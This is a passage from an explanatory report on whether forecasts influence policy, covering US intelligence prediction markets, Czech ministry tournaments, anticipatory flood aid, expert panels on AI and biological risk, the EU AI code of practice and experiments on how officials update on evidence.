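Lehner and Stastny reply that any two forecasts of the same events will be correlated. For example, a person's guesses of next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto will resemble a weather site's forecast because both are higher in summer. To allow for this, they compared each reader's personal forecasts with other readers' interpretations of the same reports. That correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same reader. The difference between the squares of these figures suggests that bias explained about 12% of the variation.

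They also argue that they were measuring how readers understand the reports, which matters more for decisions. On 22 of the 83 questions for which at least two analysts had read the report, their readings differed by 50 points or more. Two officials could therefore read the same report and form opposite ideas of the risk. The market would have prevented that, but so would stating the risk as a number in the report.

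### Why analysts left it alone

Samotin and colleagues started from five possible explanations, taken from research on technology, risk communication and bureaucracy. Between June 2021 and May 2022 they interviewed 25 people who had produced or used intelligence and knew the forecasting programmes. The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor and had a median of 12 years in government. Their main question was how to get new forecasting projects past the research stage and make them permanent.

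| Explanation | Share of interviewees | What they typically said |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office has the job of promoting them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers do not know what to do with a probability |
| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 48% | Analysts and officials need to see the track record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts have no time to experiment |
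| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrust methods they do not know |

The shares add up to more than 100% because most answers fitted more than one explanation. The top three rows represent 15, 14 and 12 of the 25 interviewees, which is too close to rank them with any confidence. The bottom two rows represent two people each.

The market threatened people's standing because it gave junior and senior analysts' forecasts the same weight and could have left a record of who had been wrong. Managers who had built careers on their knowledge of a region had little reason to welcome either. Analysts could ignore the market without risk because no office had been told to require its use.

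One interviewee explained the lack of interest by saying that major foreign policy choices rarely depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. The difference matters only when the probability at which policymakers would change their decision lies between those figures, and the market's organisers had no system for finding such choices. Another interviewee thought that the designers had tried to make intelligence more accurate when they should have made it more useful. Some analysts had never heard that the forecasts were good, and one had assumed that the market was for bored colleagues without a real job.

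These problems reinforce one another, because analysts won't cite forecasts that no superior asks for, and superiors won't ask for forecasts they never see. Many interviewees thought the solution was a "champion", a senior official, preferably with a budget, who would ask to see the crowd's forecast. One suggested putting a few forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, so that other offices would want theirs there too. Another believed that a few stories of forecasts changing a senior official's decision would persuade more analysts than any study of accuracy, though such stories were evidently scarce after ten years of the market.

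A champion can also leave, as Karnofsky did at Open Philanthropy, and senior officials change posts often, so a formal requirement would last longer. Sixty per cent of the interviewees supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it, while opponents expected analysts to treat this as a formality. Samotin and colleagues recommend giving the job to a new office under the Director of National Intelligence. Half of the 18 interviewees with a view on secrecy wanted future platforms to be entirely unclassified, which would make it easier to recruit forecasters and share the results.

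The researchers acknowledge most of the study's limits. They found interviewees through earlier forecasting projects and their own academic contacts, so enthusiasts are probably over-represented. The answers record officials' beliefs about why the market failed, which could be wrong. People who had barely used the market were unlikely to complain that it was hard to use. If a future director required analysts to use one, the two explanations at the bottom of the table might rank higher.

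The wider literature has the same gap. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles, found good evidence that training and teamwork make forecasts more accurate. Its author, Thomas Scherer, cares most about whether policies work better, and warns that more accurate forecasts do not guarantee this.

### Czech ministries and their own questions

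The American programmes produced forecasts before looking for users, whereas Czech Priorities, a Prague think tank with links to effective altruism, began with the users. Its *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* describes a 54-question tournament that the think tank ran with Metaculus from October 2022 to March 2023. The think tank wrote almost all the questions with 16 public institutions and ministry departments, on subjects such as the demand for teachers, the end of the Covid-19 pandemic and the supply of forensic experts.

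Each partner first met the organisers several times to discuss what it needed to know, and at a workshop these needs became two to four precise questions. An average of 72 forecasters then worked on the questions for about three weeks, in Czech, on a private section of Metaculus. The partner received a report with the probabilities and the forecasters' main reasons, and ideally attended a meeting about how to use it. The organisers sometimes drafted emails that officials could use to forward the results to colleagues.

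Czech Priorities found it harder to keep officials involved than to find curious ones, and it advises other organisers to expect only about a quarter of promising partners to complete the process. Officials had other work to do, and some topics could not be turned into good questions. Czech Priorities also found that partners rarely used a forecast if they wanted it because it was generally interesting or would support an argument they were already making. Forecasts had a chance of being used when they fed into analysis already under way.

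The number of forecasters active each week also fell, from about 160 to about 40 in six months. One cause was that forecasters liked variety, but the forecasts that influenced anything were often about one narrow indicator, which took hours of research and gave people little to discuss. The organisers therefore planned to use short, attractive tournaments to find talented people and a standing group of proven forecasters to answer officials' questions.

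A handful of partners acted on the results. One report concerned personal debt in a country where about 6% of the population has debts in arrears. Officials used the forecasts in redesigning the government's debt-relief process, at a time when they had too few staff and lobbyists were pressing hard. The Slovak finance ministry asked how likely various extreme scenarios for the European economy were, and used the answers to check its own judgements.

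The organisers themselves reported both cases, and they do not say what either ministry would have done without the forecasts. In the Slovak case, the forecast may have worked by confirming what officials already thought, which can be useful but would not show up in a budget. Other partners told the organisers that they had used the forecasts in their policymaking, but the organisers say they have seen no evidence of it.

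They also warn others not to expect large, measurable impacts. A large reform depends on many pieces of information and much negotiation, so nobody can attribute it to one forecast. The uses that can be traced usually involve a single, smaller decision. This explanation is plausible, but it's also convenient for forecasters, because evidence of large effects would also be missing if the forecasts had none.

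The most impressive Czech example came before the tournament. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, widely quoted estimates were that tens of thousands of refugees would reach the Czech Republic by the end of the year. Forecasters working with the think tank Czech Priorities made a quick forecast, which the think tank turned into two scenarios, of 300,000 and 500,000 refugees. More than 430,000 came. Czech Priorities used the scenarios in a study with the research organisation PAQ Research, and several ministries drew on the study when they designed programmes for housing, schools and jobs.

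A ministry that planned for 50,000 people would have had far too few beds and school places. The ministries would have discovered the mistake anyway once the refugees arrived, so the forecast probably gave them more time to prepare, which matters a lot in an emergency, but did not determine whether they acted. It also reached them as part of an ordinary policy study, with two round numbers to plan around and no probabilities, which a private office might have sent back as too technical.

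### Later platforms in Washington and London

In the United States, forecasting for policy moved to universities and think tanks. A platform called Foretell, which opened at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was meant to ease the trade-off between rigour and relevance. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes how the centre broke broad scenarios, such as growing tension between the United States and China, into measurable indicators. Foretell's 1,000 members then forecast these indicators, which included the volume of trade between the two countries and the size of the Defense Department's AI grants.

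Its successor, INFER, began in 2022 at the University of Maryland with seed money from Open Philanthropy. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, took it over and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. It was still running in May 2025 but has since closed. RAND now keeps an archive of the platform, with 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people. RAND does not explain in the archive's notice why the programme ended.

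In its review of the initiative's first year, RAND (2024) listed projects on Russian disinformation in Germany, African security and Chinese chipmaking, among others. Most of the uses it described were still to come; the forecasts on Africa, for example, were to inform future commentaries. But one unnamed government client was already using forecasts in an effort to make decision-makers more aware of unlikely but serious events.

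The chipmaking project had a clearer purpose. A RAND researcher wanted to know whether American export controls would push China into making its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The crowd forecast whether a Chinese organisation would produce one type by 2026 and a more advanced type by 2030. RAND planned to compare these forecasts with its own analysts' and use both in proposals for US policy on AI. It later published *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, which assesses the crowd's method alongside the Delphi method. The paper may help other researchers choose a method, but that would be a much smaller effect than changing an export rule.

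Even inside RAND, use of the forecasts was uneven. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, Joseph Matveyenko, who had the top accuracy score in an internal tournament, says he has not yet used the initiative's forecasts directly, though he has borrowed the technique of breaking a question into parts. His colleague Chris Adams complains about questions on very unlikely events, such as one about Venezuela and Guyana. He would rather forecast how many drones Americans will register, because RAND's projects could use a trend found in the monthly figures.

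Two American proposals try to avoid the earlier failures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends a new programme under the Director of National Intelligence, in which agencies would help write the questions and the forecasts would go into briefings that officials already receive. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, present forecasting as an addition to analysts' existing techniques, such as scenario planning. Analysts who felt threatened when forecasting competed with their written reports might accept it as a way to improve those reports.

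Britain kept its forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, inside government. It opened in April 2020 to improve the country's intelligence analysis. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reports that 1,300 civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies made more than 10,000 forecasts in its first year, using only public information. About 200 of them took part regularly. By February 2023 the platform had 2,000 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries, according to INFER (2023). INFER was about to run the same questions on its own site and compare the results.

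The clearest reported use of Cosmic Bazaar concerns Mozambique. In October 2020, when the government was mostly occupied with Covid-19, the platform carried questions about jihadist activity there. Forecasters rated the risk higher than officials had assumed, and others in government looked at the matter more closely. The forecasters turned out to be right. Their forecasts changed where analysts directed their attention, but there is no public record of what Britain did about Mozambique as a result. Still, they gave early warning on a neglected subject, which a busy intelligence service may find hard to get from its own specialists.

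### Do officials need reasons more than numbers?

The Czech partners especially liked the written reasoning in their reports. The organisers now recommend three to ten pages of explanation for a handful of questions. They advise against putting probabilities into a single chapter of a long policy document, because the numbers look out of place there. Having respected experts named on a report also helped when a partner had to show it to colleagues who knew nothing about forecasting.

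*The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* argues that forecasters' facts, reasons and models are often worth more than their final probabilities, and that most of this value is lost. Its author is a founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch and previously worked at Metaculus. A model here might estimate how often a bill passes each of three committees, so a reader who disagrees with one estimate can change it and see how the final probability changes.

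The essay attributes this to the design of tournaments. With dozens of questions to answer, a sensible competitor spends a little time on each and avoids large mistakes. Even in FRI's adversarial collaboration, participants spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or less than an hour and a half on each. The author once spent half a day on one Supreme Court case that had seemed easy and was still improving the forecast at the end. FutureSearch sells forecasts with reasons, so the author has a commercial interest in the argument, but the point about incentives does not depend on that interest.

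Evidence from the American agencies on the importance of transparency is mixed. Only two of the 25 interviewees gave lack of transparency as a reason for the market's failure. But when Samotin and colleagues asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most wanted to know how the method worked, and some wanted to know who the forecasters were or what evidence they had used. One said that officials struggled to interpret a probability without knowing the reasoning behind it.

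The comparison of the market with intelligence reports offers slight evidence that a report's reasoning can help readers even when its forecast does not. Five readers gave their own probabilities before and after reading each report. In 37 cases a reader moved away from the report's apparent forecast, and in 32 of those the new probability was more accurate. For example, a reader might start at 60%, decide that the report implied 75%, and still drop to 25% after reading its explanation of the causes. These cases were a small part of the data, and the readers did not become significantly more accurate overall. Some may also have changed their minds because of recent news.

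Collecting more text won't be enough, though, because somebody still has to turn the crowd's comments into an argument that an official can check. This is skilled work, and a tournament's scoring rules don't reward it. Forecasters on the RAND platform and its predecessors wrote 183,752 rationales, about nine for every ten forecasts. No official could read them all, and many would have repeated the same news stories. FORPOL offered prizes for good explanations, which raised the general standard, but forecasters did not compete to write outstanding ones.

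Written reasons for a forecast take a lot of work, and people can sometimes do without them. Few people who carry an umbrella on a day with a 70% chance of rain have looked at the meteorologist's model. They trust the number because forecasters have a long record on the same kind of question, and they already know what to do if rain is likely. An official facing a possible coup usually has no such record to rely on and no obvious response, so the official needs the reasons as well as the number.

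### Aid money that a forecast releases

Forecasts regularly change what people do in one area of government and charity work, which aid agencies call anticipatory action. The agencies agree in advance which forecast will release money, how much it will release and what the money will buy. When the forecast crosses the agreed level, they pay without a new debate.

In 2020, the United Nations used forecasts to trigger aid for floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. Agencies would begin preparing if a long-range model gave more than a 50% chance of a severe flood, of a size expected about once in five years. They would start distributing aid if a forecast for the next five days then showed the river rising past a set level. The forecasts met both conditions in July, and the UN's emergency fund provided about $5.2 million. The World Food Programme used part of it to send roughly $53 to each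 of about 23,000 households.

The economist Ashley Pople and colleagues later surveyed households that had received the cash and similar ones that had not. Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better, and they had lost fewer of their possessions. This was not a randomised trial, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The main comparison is also between cash and no cash. Measuring what the forecast itself contributed would require a comparison with households that received the same amount after the flood.

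Even so, the link between forecast and decision is much clearer here than in the intelligence agencies or the Czech ministries. Everyone had accepted the 50% threshold before the rain came, so no analyst had to persuade a minister that week and no official had to work out what a probability meant. If the flood had not come, staff could have pointed to the plan they had followed. Some false alarms are expected with a 50% trigger, and they are fairly cheap because a poor family can use $53 in a dry year too.

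Few tournament questions could work this way. Rivers flood often enough for planners to look back over past seasons and check how often a trigger would have released money, and how often it would have missed a flood. Nobody can do that for the first AI system able to replace human researchers, or for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The right response to either is also in dispute, so officials could not agree on a plan in advance even if they trusted the forecast. (Some AI companies do set capability thresholds beforehand, but those generally depend on tests of what a system can already do.)

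People would also try to manipulate a crowd forecast that triggered payments. A contractor who would profit from a payment could join the tournament and push the probability up, whereas a village that wants cash can't alter a meteorological model. Organisers could limit this risk by using a small group of vetted forecasters, but they would lose the openness that makes tournaments attractive.

Agreeing in advance to act on a forecast is best suited to events that recur, can be measured quickly and call for a response that is useful even after a false alarm. Several of the Czech questions nearly meet these criteria, including those on hospital admissions and the demand for teachers. A ministry could also decide now to reserve housing in the next refugee crisis as soon as a trusted group of forecasters puts the chance of 300,000 arrivals above 50%. It would have to choose the forecasters, set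 aside the money and accept that some of the beds might stay empty.

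## AI forecasts in policy reports, laws and company safety rules

Governments commission reports on AI's future, and a European code now has companies predict when their models will become more dangerous. Rosenberg says FRI's forecasts have influenced this kind of work. His public evidence is mainly that the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and some RAND reports cite them. Governments have not agreed on an AI forecast that would trigger action, as a river forecast triggers flood aid.

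### What the policy reports took from the panels

World leaders asked for the International AI Safety Report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In a foreword, the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes that the team drew on new research by FRI and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to give policymakers more specific forecasts and scenarios. His statement is better evidence than a footnote because it comes from someone who used the forecasts.

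Bengio and colleagues cite LEAP only twice, both times in the section on what AI may be able to do by 2030. They report that experts saw a 50% chance of AI scoring 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath. They also report that experts expected cultural resistance, infrastructure needs and opposition from regulators to limit the use of driverless vehicles in 2030. The mathematics forecast already looked cautious when the report came out in February 2026, because it implied much slower gains than in 2025, when the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7%.

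Neither forecast supports a recommendation, because the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The closest it comes in that section is to call it essential for policymakers to plan for several scenarios, because nobody can reliably predict AI's abilities or their effects. The report could have given the same advice without the panel.

The OECD supplied four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible but give no probabilities. A finance minister deciding how much to spend on retraining workers needs a rough idea of how likely each scenario is, which an expert panel could provide. LEAP's question about scenarios for 2030 does not provide these probabilities, because respondents predicted vote shares instead.

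More surprisingly, the section on biological and chemical weapons omits all the figures from an earlier FRI panel on how much AI would raise the risk of an epidemic and how much safeguards would lower it. The section covers AI's scores on biology tests and trials of whether it helps novices, and the writers conclude that the effect on overall risk is very uncertain.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's annual collection of data on AI, uses LEAP differently, as a record of what experts believe. It lists the panel among the sources for its chapter on public opinion, alongside surveys by Ipsos, Pew and others. A legislator can use that record to see how far experts and voters disagree without assuming that the experts are right.

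There is less evidence from RAND. Its report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes the advantage of surveying the same people repeatedly, a point about method that doesn't depend on what the panel predicted. RAND also asked about AI risks on its own forecasting platform. One question, *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025), drew 327 forecasts from 67 people and resolved on 1 July 2026. The platform is now closed, so officials cannot use it to ask about the following year.

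### Rules that call for forecasts

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most capable general-purpose models. They can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code define tiers of risk, usually according to what a model can do, and describe the safeguards that each tier requires. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached.

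Signatories can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. They may draw on surveys, combined forecasts and estimates made with other companies. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The code also suggests gathering evidence about a risk through expert panels and forecasts of trends in computing power, data, energy and algorithms.

The code guarantees that someone will read these forecasts, which was never assured for the US intelligence agencies' prediction market. It also ties the forecasts to a decision, since a company that expects to reach the next tier within a year has good reason to start building that tier's safeguards now.

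However, a company can meet the requirement with a range of dates from its own staff. The code does not require companies to consult outside forecasters, or to score their old estimates once a model reaches the tier. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office but only have to publish summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Outsiders may therefore never learn whose estimates were good. Companies also have a motive to predict late dates, since an early date could lead people to ask why the safeguards aren't ready. The AI Office could reduce this problem by keeping the estimates and checking them against what happened.

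Companies may want forecasts of what governments will do. In FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the ninth wave of LEAP, panellists predicted when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. They also answered questions on catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, losses from cybercrime and democratic decline in the largest economies. A company planning a launch could use the forecast about restrictions, but it would be much less useful to the government that decides whether to impose them.

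Forecasts have had a smaller role in companies' own safety frameworks. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop so that it had time to prepare. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy called for informal forecasts of whether a model's test results would improve before the next full round of testing. Anthropic also promised to seek outside experts' advice on its assessments, which organisations like FRI could provide. Neither company promised to use a tournament or a forecasting panel. Both have since revised these documents.

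Test results have been the usual reason for adding safeguards. *AI and biological risk*, a forecaster's summary of the companies' thresholds, lists the main testing methods as benchmarks, red teaming (trying to get dangerous help out of a model) and simulated trials of how much AI helps people. Bengio and colleagues describe three cases from 2025. OpenAI applied its safeguards for "high capability" models for the first time, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 at a stricter safety level than any of its earlier models, and Google DeepMind added protections after a version of Gemini 2.5 set off an early-warning alert. OpenAI and Anthropic could not rule out that their models could help novices make biological weapons, though they had no definitive evidence of it.

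No forecast appears in these explanations, as Bengio and colleagues summarise them. But "could not rule it out" doesn't specify how likely a disaster has to be before safeguards are worth the inconvenience to legitimate researchers. FRI's panel on biological risk tried to answer that question, which can't be settled by testing the model.

### The panel on AI and biological risk

In FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Both groups then said how their estimates would change under 13 scenarios about AI's abilities, and how they would change if governments and companies adopted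 certain safeguards.

In one scenario, panellists had to suppose that AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test's questions are about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong.

| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
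| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

There were two kinds of safeguards. AI companies would keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking, which means using tricks to get round a model's refusals. Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The superforecasters gave similar estimates of how much AI would raise the risk.

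The estimate for safeguards may be FRI's most useful published figure on AI for officials, because it concerns measures they could adopt. The forecast counts only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, so a reduction of 0.85 percentage points means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year, which a government can weigh against the costs. But officials have to take the estimate largely on trust, as they do with other conditional policy forecasts.

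The panel's forecast of when AI would match the top virologists was easier to check, and it was badly wrong. The median respondent expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers tested human virologists for comparison because of the 1.5% estimate, and found that AI had already crossed the threshold. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now outperform human experts in the experts' own areas of virology.

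The forecast affected one decision, the researchers' choice of what to measure next. A government that relied on the forecast date and planned to have DNA screening ready by 2030 would have been about five years late.

Later in 2025 FRI was able to compare forecasts with the results of a laboratory trial. A non-profit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of virus. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and others to use AI models as well, including models with their biological safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 forecasters expected.

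| | Completed all three tasks with internet only | Completed all three with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster (of 30) | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist (of 17) | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain, but the typical forecaster clearly expected AI to help much more than it did. If the trial split its participants about evenly, around five people succeeded without AI and four with it, and with numbers that small the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The trial was also limited to AI models from summer 2025.

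Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, having seen the results and one another's answers. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the first survey, a quarter of forecasters had put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter had put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. An official who would require DNA screening only if the risk were above 0.1% would get opposite advice from these two groups. The estimates were closer together in the second survey.

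The starting figure of 0.3% is hard to reconcile with the earlier panel's forecast. That panel's median expert had expected the risk to be 1.5% once AI matched the best virologists, which it had already done when Parry and colleagues ran their survey. Their definition of an outbreak was also slightly broader, since it included one that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels differed in composition, and the companies' new safeguards may have reassured some people. Forecasters may also have overestimated how much a test result would change their minds. A company that had used the first panel's forecast as its new risk estimate would have had a figure five times as high as the second panel's.

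Forecasters therefore underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated the practical help it would give novices. A safety rule tied to the virology test would have triggered safeguards in 2025, but one tied to the laboratory trial would not have.

The forecasters also estimated how the risk would change if the trial were repeated with different results. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3%. They expected only 7% to succeed with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A company or regulator could use these estimates to decide in advance how to respond to each result, though it would be unwise to assume that the higher success rates are years away.

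Rosenberg thinks panels work best alongside detailed research. His example is the work of Luca Righetti, an FRI adviser who helped write the first biorisk study. Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines his own estimates with estimates that FRI helped collect from six experts and five superforecasters.

### Influence that outsiders cannot check

Rosenberg claims that FRI has influenced AI companies' scaling policies and senior US security officials, but most of the influence he claims is confidential. He says that some of the work on scaling policies involved focused partnerships, and that FRI has informed research at important American and British agencies. He also says that FRI has presented to or is in touch with bodies including the Congressional Budget Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation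 and Technology.

These claims vary in strength. An agency can invite a speaker without using anything the speaker says. Rosenberg gives only one example of interest from national security officials, and it concerns ForecastBench, whose results had suggested that AI could match top human forecasters within about a year. Those officials may have been more interested in AI as a forecasting tool than in forecasts of AI risk.

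Companies and security agencies have good reasons for secrecy, since a list of the threats they worry about most could help an attacker. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether advice changed a policy. Abramovitch offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and said that seeing the private cases might be persuasive. Abramovitch also wanted FRI to estimate how much each changed decision was worth and how much more likely FRI had made it.

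Another critic argued that saying forecasting "informed" a policy isn't enough, and that forecasting's defenders assume the influence was good without showing it. Rosenberg agreed, and replied that FRI had shared details of its cases with its funders and had them assess the value. He also said that FRI has targets for prominent citations.

Funders can see more than the public can, but they have already chosen to pay for the work and may hear about it mainly from FRI. Their reaction is also hard to interpret, since Coefficient Giving closed its forecasting fund but continued the key grants. Citation targets are a poor substitute, because FRI can be mentioned in the foreword of a major report without changing a decision. An independent reviewer bound to secrecy could do better by asking the company's staff what they had planned before they saw the forecast, then publishing a verdict without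 the details.

Even if FRI did influence a scaling policy, that might not matter much. The critic who expected the companies to behave the same with or without FRI also thought that their policies were not very good, or that the companies ignored them in favour of profit. Public evidence gives some support to the view that the companies would have behaved the same without FRI, since they cited their own tests to explain their new safeguards in 2025. Rosenberg's reply did not address either point.

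He did respond to the suspicion that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk had weakened the policies. He said that FRI's work with companies has mostly been about biological and cybersecurity risks and the safeguards against them, subjects on which superforecasters and specialists have agreed relatively closely. FRI has also completed private research on AI and cybersecurity and intends to publish some of it.

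The biorisk panel partly supports him. Experts and superforecasters agreed that certain AI abilities would greatly increase the risk, which is an argument for stronger safeguards. But both groups also predicted that AI would reach the virology threshold years later than it did, and a company that relied on their date could have delayed those safeguards. Whether FRI made a company's policy stronger or weaker may depend on which forecasts the company used, and Rosenberg cannot disclose that.

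### AI 2027 and METR's trend

Some AI forecasts have reached senior officials without a tournament or an expert panel. In May 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others had published the month before. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. FRI's public examples include no named reader that senior, but Vance did not say that *AI 2027* had changed any decision.

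METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete are more prominent in policy work than LEAP. Bengio and colleagues cite LEAP in two sentences, but they chart METR's trend and base one of their main points about 2030 on it. AI could complete half-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and the length of task it could complete at that rate was doubling about every seven months. If that continued, they wrote, AI would be able to handle tasks lasting several days by 2030.

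A minister can quickly understand this kind of forecast and check it whenever METR tests a new model, but it is also easy to misread. Bengio and colleagues warn that many jobs need a success rate well above 80%, and that METR's tasks leave out many of the complications of real work, such as missing information.

The trend also went out of date quickly. In May 2026, three months after the International AI Safety Report came out, METR reported a result of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos preview. At one doubling every seven months, AI would have needed about a year and a half to get there from half an hour. Policymakers who relied on the trend would have underestimated AI, as would those who relied on the expert panel.

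The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when AI would complete eight-hour tasks on METR's measure. The superforecasters' median answer was 2028 and the public's was 2037. METR ran a pilot survey on whether AI progress would soon speed up so much that six years' worth took only two. Bengio and colleagues report that experts in AI forecasting gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Forecasters can also influence a policy report by commenting on drafts, and Lifland and Righetti were both informal reviewers of the International AI Safety Report.

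Lifland has worked on both kinds of forecasting and agrees with Abramovitch that the record of tournaments is not great. He now prefers work that involves deep thinking and gives people new ways to understand a problem, such as *AI 2027* and Open Philanthropy's long reports on AI. He thinks the main value of this work does not come from specific numerical predictions.

That could explain why a vice-president would read a scenario. A scenario shows how one event might lead to another, including events nobody had thought to ask forecasters about. But a vivid story can persuade readers even if it is inaccurate, and it is harder to score than a list of probabilities. Lifland and Kokotajlo have graded their scenario's predictions for 2025, but readers who remember only the plot may never see the grades.

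Abramovitch expects *AI 2027* to damage its authors' cause, because failed predictions could make people distrust later warnings about AI safety. In the scenario, robots and their factories fill large parts of the oceans by early 2030. Abramovitch would bet that they will cover less than a fifth of the oceans even by the end of 2032. Lifland puts the chance that they will cover at least a fifth by then at about one in three. He shares Abramovitch's worry but is unsure how serious it is. He thinks many readers will still give the scenario some credit if its main events happen roughly as described but a few years late.

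He still has hope for tournaments. As powerful AI gets closer, he expects important questions to become easier to define and forecasters to have better trends to work from. He also expects there to be many smaller questions, and AI systems could do much of the work of answering them.

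## Experiments on whether officials act on evidence and forecasts

Czech officials used forecasts when they redesigned debt relief, but nobody knows what they would have done without them. Interviews, such as those with US intelligence professionals, can suggest why officials ignored a forecast, but they also can't show what officials would have done without it. An experiment can estimate this by giving information to some randomly chosen officials and not others. On average, the two groups have read the same news and face the same pressures, so a difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from the information.

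Officials' values influence both the evidence they look for and the decisions they make, which is a further reason to randomise (Nakajima 2021, *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*). An official who already favours a policy may seek out a forecast that supports it, and a case study would then show a forecast followed by a matching decision, even if the forecast had no effect on it.

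Information can change what officials believe, what they say should be done, and what their government does. Most experiments on officials measure only the first two, which researchers can do in a short survey. Measuring changes in policy takes months or years of follow-up.

### How far officials change their minds

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran an experiment on beliefs with 764 Brazilian officials from 579 municipalities. Almost half were mayors. Each official guessed how much a programme for young children would raise cognitive skills in their own municipality, and could then bid for the result of a trial from Colombia, Jamaica or the United States. They bid with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and on average offered 45 of their 100 tickets, worth roughly $36. The price in tickets was usually zero, so most officials saw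 a result whatever they had bid.

The researchers then asked for a new estimate and worked out how much weight officials had given to the result:

New estimate = (1 − weight) × old estimate + weight × reported result

The weight ranges from 0, if the official ignored the result, to 1, if the official adopted it completely. The average was about one-third, so an official who had expected a gain of 0.42 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) and saw a result of 0.20 would typically revise that estimate to about 0.35.

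Individual officials varied a lot. About 28% did not change their estimate at all, 15% moved away from the result and 13% moved past it. Some of this is due to rounding, because officials could only answer in steps of 0.1. They gave more weight to larger studies, but not as much more as the difference in size justified. The Colombian trial had 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one, so under simple assumptions its result should have counted about 11 times as heavily relative to an official's own estimate, but it counted only 1.8 times as heavily.

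Nakajima's experiment comes closer to testing forecasts. In it, 2,079 officials from US state and local education agencies predicted how much an expansion of charter schools (publicly funded schools run independently) would raise maths scores in an unnamed city. On average, they predicted an increase of 0.03 standard deviations. The city was Boston, where a study had measured an increase of 0.22.

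Nakajima randomly divided the officials into four groups. One received no further information, one saw a forecast of 0.04 by other education officials, and one saw a forecast of 0.25 by researchers. The fourth saw the researchers' forecast with a short, plain explanation of how the researchers made it, using the lotteries that assign places at oversubscribed schools.

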